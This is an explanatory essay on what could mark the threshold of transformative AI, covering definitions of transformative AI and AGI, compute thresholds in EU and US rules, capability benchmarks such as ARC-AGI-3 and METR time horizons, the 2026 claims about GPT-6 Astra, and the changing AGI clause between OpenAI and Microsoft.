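# What marks the threshold of transformative AI: capability, computing power, speed of research or institutional readiness

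## What does transformative AI mean, and what is a threshold for it meant to do?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It gave researchers in AI safety and policy a way to discuss very large effects of AI without first agreeing what kind of machine would produce them. (The word has nothing to do with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as AISafety.info, an introductory website, points out.)

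Researchers disagree about what would show that an AI-driven transformation had begun. Some look to the level of machine intelligence, and others to the amount of computing power, how much AI speeds up AI research, or changes in the economy. Each proposal sets a threshold, a point on some measure at which people agree to say that a new period has begun or that a duty applies. Some people think governance, shared objectives and accountability will do more to decide the outcome than anything these thresholds measure.

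### Karnofsky's definition

Open Philanthropy judges a cause partly by its importance, meaning how many people it affects and how deeply, and tries to imagine the largest effect the cause could have. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) did this by asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in the cause's field could compare. For most causes, Karnofsky thought the answer was no. The developments that came to mind were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, because both permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Both also seemed to come largely from applied human intelligence, in the form of new technologies and ideas, and AI might supply such intelligence. Since two such events had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, Karnofsky saw no good reason to dismiss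 another as impossible.

The rough definition, then, is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgement and added a more detailed version, under which AI counts as transformative if it fits any of three descriptions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit with driving a transition of that size.
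- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or most wages in 2016.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself drives such a transition.

The detailed definition is less precise than it seems. Its descriptions about science and about surveillance or weapons both repeat the historical comparison, so nobody can apply them with confidence until the transition has happened and people have debated what drove it. Only the description about jobs and wages gives observers something to check beforehand. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

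In a later note, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who met the definition underestimated the size of change it requires, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

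The term transformative AI describes what happens to society, while two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe what a machine can do. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a less restrictive idea. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did without being AGI, because it could still be poor at many things people do easily. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios,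 adds harsher cases. In one, which would not require AGI either, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and make its own rule extremely stable.

The word superintelligence now has a second meaning in US federal documents, which makes it harder for American readers to interpret. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives the new term the meaning "artificial intelligence" already has in the US Code: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition covers an ordinary spam filter. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. Outside federal documents, superintelligence still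 usually means something close to Bostrom's definition.

### Levels of transformation

By 2019, writers were using "transformative" for anything from existing AI to a new industrial revolution. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected the existing definitions and found some of them circular. For example, Allan Dafoe wrote in 2018 of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which explains "transformative" by "radical" without specifying how much change is radical. Definitions that name the agricultural or industrial revolution avoid this circularity because they refer to events outside the definition, but they don't specify what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution, or how AI would bring about such a change.

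Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define a transformation as a practically irreversible change in some part of human life. They distinguish how broad it is, meaning how many parts of life it reaches, from how extreme it is, meaning how large the change is for the time it takes. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war between great powers but left most of daily life alone. Electricity reached nearly everything, but it did not shift the long-run trend in measures of human welfare as the industrial revolution did. The first version of their paper had two levels of transformative AI, and the revised version has three.

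| Level | Change the AI could bring | Historical analogue | AI that might bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Drone swarms, AI-driven surveillance |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life; a general rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Everyday control of machines by language, automated decision-making |
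| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to shift measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that looked permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

The middle row can mislead. Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the bottom row, and "transformative AI" without a qualifier usually carries that larger meaning.

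All three levels refer to AI with the *potential* to bring the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose the word because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI will do to society. The effects depend on politics as well as engineering. For example, whether a government blankets a country in AI surveillance depends on more than whether the software works. Defining the levels by potential rather than actual effects means they can be applied before the effects occur, but each application is then a forecast, and two careful people can disagree about the same system's potential with no way to settle the disagreement.

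### Compute, inference and benchmarks

Most of the proposed thresholds use a few technical terms. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion such operations a second. At that rate, it would perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a figure that appears in European law, would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, and more in practice because real training runs do not keep every chip at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimate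 that the compute used to train AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Using more of it can improve results, because the model can work through a problem at length or make many attempts and keep the best. Two systems with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they achieve.

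A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can compare models. Scores come out too high if the test questions were in the training data, a problem called data contamination. Even without contamination, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

### What people use thresholds for

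Forecasters need a threshold so that people who predict different dates are predicting the same event. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. Convergence Analysis uses the same milestone to plan for different futures, since transformative AI a century away leaves time for research, while transformative AI two years away may call for drastic action at once. Other forecasters prefer narrower milestones that are easier to recognise. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the sequence of milestones that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses. The sequence begins with an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

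Contracts and laws need a threshold for another reason, which is to trigger consequences when a party crosses it. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that tests AI systems, cites a 2024 press report that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI financially, as $100 billion in profits. This definition fails as a theory of intelligence, but accountants can check it. In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the European rule as in force and the American one as revoked. Heim and Koessler call such a threshold an "initial filter",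 which picks out the models that regulators should examine more closely. Neither rule was meant to mark the start of a new era.

A threshold can also serve as a warning. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks built from if-then commitments, in which the company commits to taking a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. This works only if the warning comes before the harm, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone doubt that anyone can rely on that order. Domesticated crops and steam power were in use before the revolutions people associate with them. AI might follow the same course, with changes on the scale of electricity coming first, or its most extreme effects might arrive without a milder stage before them.

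Finally, historians use thresholds to date periods, so it matters which date they mean. Convergence Analysis separates the day someone develops transformative AI from the day organisations deploy it and the day society changes. Open Philanthropy's note adds another date, when the outcome becomes more or less inevitable. It suggests that the industrial revolution may have reached this point by 1810, though most of the effects came later. People who disagree about whether the transition to transformative AI has begun may only have different dates in mind.

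### What makes a good threshold

Heim and Koessler list the features that make training compute useful to a regulator. Compute tracks risk, is easy to measure and is hard to get around. Developers can estimate it before they train a model, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. It also tracks cost, so the burden of regulation falls mainly on rich companies. Most of these features matter outside regulation too, and they can be summarized as four tests. A threshold must be visible in time to act, be measurable, track what people care about and be hard to game.

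The tests involve a trade-off between tracking what matters and being early and easy to measure. Karnofsky's definition tracks what matters almost by construction, because it sets the threshold at the great social change itself, but it may give no notice of that change. Training compute gives notice and is easy to count, but Heim and Koessler call it only a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. They name three better proxies, all much harder to measure: direct tests of capability, estimates of risk, and effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms.

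Companies may game a threshold when crossing it costs or earns them money. They can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, or use creative accounting to meet or avoid a profit target. Compute thresholds seem harder to game because, as Heim and Koessler argued in 2024, a developer who cuts training compute to stay under a legal limit will generally get a weaker model. This argument has become somewhat weaker as developers have learned to get more out of inference. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability which needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts.

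How much each test matters depends on what the threshold is used for. A historian can wait a century for good data and doesn't have to worry about people gaming the threshold. A legislator has to act sooner, on a threshold that people may try to evade, and may reasonably accept a cruder measure that is available early.

### Marking, causing and going well

Much of the argument over thresholds confuses three claims about a proposed factor: that it marks the transition, that it causes the transition, and that it decides whether the transition goes well. The industrial revolution shows how much the marker, the cause and the deciding factor can differ.

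The number of steam engines in a region is a fair marker of whether it had industrialised by a given date. Robert Ayres, whose chronology Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use, counts five technological transformations since 1770. The first, from 1770 to 1800, was the shift from water power to the large-scale use of coal, and steam was the technology that went with it.

Whether steam caused the change is much less clear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone credit steam in one passage with at least starting the industrial revolution, but in another they find no clear evidence that any single technology ever produced a change of that size. They suspect that such changes come from clusters of technologies interacting with other conditions in society. The growth figures also count against a simple explanation based on steam. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates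 English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and finds no growth before 1600 and steady growth after it, which puts the start about a century before anyone built a practical steam engine. Steam may still have contributed to the later acceleration. In the working-paper version, Bouscasse and colleagues (2021) put productivity growth at 2% a decade up to 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output during the industrial revolution to the falling importance of land in production.

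A threshold can also be hard to recognize in time. Growth of 5% a decade is about half a percent a year, up from a fifth of a percent before. Nobody alive in 1815 could have distinguished that increase from the effects of harvests and wars, and economists were still revising its starting date two centuries later.

Whether the industrial revolution went well is a separate question, and the answer depends on whom one asks and when. Real wages in England stagnated through the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries even as productivity rose. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to rapid population growth, which neither the steam engine nor the law controlled. Conditions inside the mills did depend on law. The Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours in most British textile mills and created inspectors to enforce the limits. The act didn't cause the industrial revolution and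 isn't used to date it, but it mattered more to children working in the mills than the power of the engines did.

The same separation applies to AI, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Training compute marks the arrival of transformative AI if the two reliably occur together, even if better algorithms caused most of the progress. Showing that compute causes the transition requires evidence of what would have happened with less of it. The claim that institutions decide whether the transition goes well is compatible with any of the proposed markers, and testing it requires comparing societies with similar technology but different institutions.

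## Can a level of intelligence mark the threshold?

Many people expect the transition to begin when machines become as intelligent as people, so they treat AGI as the threshold. The idea has practical advantages. A system has to exist before it can change society, so a capability threshold should give some warning of the change. Researchers can also test a model within days of its release, whereas its effects on society may take decades to show.

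It is hard to decide which abilities count, how good a system must be at them and how reliably it must perform. People who decide differently can disagree about whether the same model is AGI. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president suggested that the AGI era had begun.

### How capability definitions work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", a definition METR quotes in its guide to the subject. A system that needs a person to check every step would not qualify, and neither would one that only equals human workers. The hardest phrase to apply is "most economically valuable work", because the charter does not specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages, or whether to include physical work.

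In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. It also changes as machines improve, since work that a machine does cheaply tends to fall in price. A system might do most of the work that was valuable in 2018 but not most of what is valuable when someone tests it. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI avoids this problem by referring to jobs and wages as of 2016.

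*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a grid that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle. To earn a level in the "general" column, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
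| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators such as Imagen | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

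The grid shows why "as intelligent as a human" is ambiguous. Stockfish beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, while the first version of ChatGPT could attempt almost any written task but did many of them badly. Morris and colleagues thought "competent" general AI came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. But they did not choose the tasks that would decide a system's level, so the grid alone cannot settle whether a system has reached a given level.

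DeepMind partly filled this gap with a paper in March 2026. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, the paper divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares models with ordinary people on each. It described the models of the time as ahead of most people in mathematics and factual memory, but behind in learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties it thought researchers were least able to measure.

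Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* and produced a single score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of intelligence tests. They tested models on each domain with tasks adapted from human tests, for a maximum of ten points per domain. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored as follows.

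| Domain | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Total | 57 |

On this measure, GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, and GPT-4, from 2023, was at 27%. The breakdown by ability shows that GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but could not retain anything it learned from one conversation to the next.

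The total is harder to interpret. It depends on the choice to use equal weights, and moving five points of weight from speed to mathematics would raise GPT-5's score to 60.5. The total can also hide a crippling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. The total can also understate how transformative a system could be, because one that was deaf and slow might still transform science.

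### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and suggested that people might one day trace the creation of AGI to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

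Brockman's colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system that deserved to be called AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Information Age notes that Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

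The AGI Society, which represents researchers who have long worked on general intelligence, responded a week after the release with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation; Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid for; and Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have since proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

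Astra's results were strong but uneven. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a computer-use test and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Nobody had tested Astra against several of the older proposals, and the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game. GPT-4.5 had passed that test, the main benchmark of machine intelligence since 1950, in 2025. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* remarks that the achievement barely made the news.

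The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The work is relevant to what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it isn't evidence that Astra alone is AGI.

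### One model, two scores

Brockman put particular weight on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions that successful players needed.

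ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different results because it used two harnesses, the software that passes a model information, gives it tools and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

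| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning strongly affected Astra's score with the standard harness but hardly affected it with the adapter. Astra did far better with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its notes. This suggests that the model's main limitation under the standard harness was losing its earlier reasoning, rather than failing to understand the games.

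It is unclear which score better reflects Astra's intelligence. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But the human players remembered their reasoning between moves, so in that respect the adapter gave Astra conditions closer to theirs. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

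A capability threshold has to apply to a model together with its software, which can improve after the model's release. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the example of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that scored 30.2%. Nvidia then built a harness with which the model cleared every level, without any change to its parameters. A test on release day can therefore miss a capability that appears a few weeks later, when somebody writes better software for the model.

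Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication, some of them in its competitors' favour. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI is less critical. He says scores often shift in the last hours before a launch and suggests that companies should state what changed.

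ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change but declined to call the model AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Other measurements support that caution. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, gave Astra the same score on its general index as its predecessor.

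The best models soon reached near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for the best Google and Anthropic models. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

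The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition, and the Scientific American article lists chess, Go and image recognition among the abilities that stopped seeming special. But replacing a test can also be reasonable. Researchers chose chess as a proxy because they assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. Deep Blue showed that this assumption was wrong, so they had good reason to drop the proxy.

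### Time horizons

A measure without a fixed maximum score avoids some of these problems. In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
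2. It pays skilled professionals to do them and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
3. The model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

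The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

When *t* equals *h*, this equals one half. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup> must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4<sup>1/*k*</sup>. If a model's success falls gradually as *t* grows, *k* is small and the 80% horizon is much shorter than *h*.

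The loss is large in practice. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, copied from METR's evaluation. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% thus cut the horizon by a factor of about 5.5, which corresponds to a *k* of roughly 0.8. Taken literally, the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty ones. Even the 80% figure depends partly on results from much harder tasks. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the top and bottom of the range separately, so improvement on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

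Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

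Faisal's report doesn't give the reliability level behind the working-week figure. If it is a 50% horizon and Astra's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, Astra's 80% horizon would be about seven hours. The drop may be steeper. Huxiu reports a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, a factor of about ten. It attributes these figures to GPT-6, although 12 hours matches the earlier figure for Opus 4.6.

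The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Before the November update, METR described any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, and it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *How to game the METR plot* points out that at one stage only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered, so a company could move its model's horizon by training on a few similar problems.

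*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

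The rapid growth is real, but a particular value, such as 40 hours, does not mark a precise threshold. The horizon also depends on the type of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the human times come from people with no previous knowledge of the project, whom METR compares to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the project well might need far less time, so an eight-hour horizon amounts to less than an experienced employee's working day.

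The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Companies train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is much easier when a computer can check success, as it can in programming and mathematics. It is harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

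The gap between test tasks and ordinary work looks large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Those estimates were extrapolated from a separate index of model ability rather than measured by METR, and employees may give models unclear or impossible requests that METR would never include. Still, it is hard to attribute all of a more than 30-fold difference to these problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

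### Small errors in long tasks

A model with impressive scores may still fail at things people find easy. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that Astra could be caught out by something trivial for an eight-year-old.

Even rare mistakes matter in a long piece of work. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. That accuracy may be good enough for an assistant whose supervisor can catch occasional mistakes, but it may be far too low for a system that works alone for days, unless the system can find and correct its own mistakes.

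Most benchmarks record what a model can do on a good attempt, but the OpenAI charter's "highly autonomous" systems would need to perform well almost every time. The same model could therefore pass a capability threshold or fall well short of it, depending on which standard the definition uses. Unreliability probably also delays economic effects, because an employer who has to check all of a model's work saves less by using it.

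### Has generality already arrived?

Some of the disagreement about AGI would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived several years ago. He argues that people have confused generality with superhuman ability, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask them for almost anything, including things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay.

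Language models learn to predict the next word. The argument depends on Agüera y Arcas's claim that doing this well requires so much knowledge of the world that it makes every other intellectual ability possible. He calls language "AGI-complete". Human brains seem to work differently, since people who lose the ability to speak after a brain injury can often still do mathematics or play chess. In language models, he says, language and reasoning are not cleanly separated.

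If Agüera y Arcas is right, generality is a poor threshold for transformative AI, because AI would have crossed it by 2023 without anything like an industrial revolution following at once. The important change after that was in how good the general systems became, which is a matter of degree.

Two other veterans of the field think AI still lacks something essential. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how current systems learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a human and would learn and reason better, despite having read far less.

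Goertzel's objection has become harder to defend if "creative" means producing something new, because OpenAI's systems have solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. He may instead mean having original aims or taste, and METR's finding about research designs gives that version some support. Bach's objection is about efficiency. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than people did, but it had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model is efficient if only the learning inside the game counts, but Bach would include the training. Neither objection shows that such a system could not transform society. It might do so even if it learned inefficiently and had no taste of its own, as long as people supplied the taste.

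Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) reject the question. In *The Myth of AGI*, they argue that "AGI" refers to no particular technology and that its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. They say talk of AGI makes a program that predicts words sound capable of fixing public services or climate change, and helps executives attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They connect this talk to the Stargate data-centre project and to an attempt in the US House of Representatives to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

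Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as proficient at one thing is outdated, since a word-predictor with a single skill would not have reached Astra's results in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games. But their point about interests doesn't depend on that description. Brockman and Huang both gain if investors believe that AGI has arrived, and neither gave a definition that would let anyone show they were wrong. Their interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to prefer tests that outsiders run.

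### The AGI clause

For several years the meaning of AGI was also a commercial matter between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that the money would support its work on AGI. According to Huxiu, Microsoft's Azure became OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Microsoft gained commercial rights to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI insisted that if its board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to the technology that followed. The contract did not define AGI precisely. The stated purpose of the exception was to keep such an important technology from becoming a private company's property.

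The companies then changed the condition several times, and in the end removed it.

| Date | What depended on AGI | How AGI was to be established |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights to later technology | A declaration by OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | Microsoft's exclusive rights | Reportedly, also the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | Exclusive rights, revenue sharing and access to research methods | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by an independent expert panel |
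| April 2026 | Nothing: payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 | No test |

The original clause gave the two companies opposite interests. OpenAI would benefit from declaring AGI early, since this would free its most valuable technology from Microsoft's claims. Microsoft would benefit from a late declaration, or none. OpenAI also controlled the board that would decide. It had reasons for restraint, since it depended on Microsoft's money and computers and could expect a fight over any declaration that looked opportunistic. But the threat of a declaration was useful in negotiations even if OpenAI never carried it out.

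The reported profit test gave Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI's board couldn't simply announce $100 billion in profits, as it could announce AGI. But profit also depends on prices, competition and spending on data centres. OpenAI could have built a system that surpassed every human expert and still failed the test because it was investing all its revenue. It could also have passed by selling a very popular product of modest intelligence.

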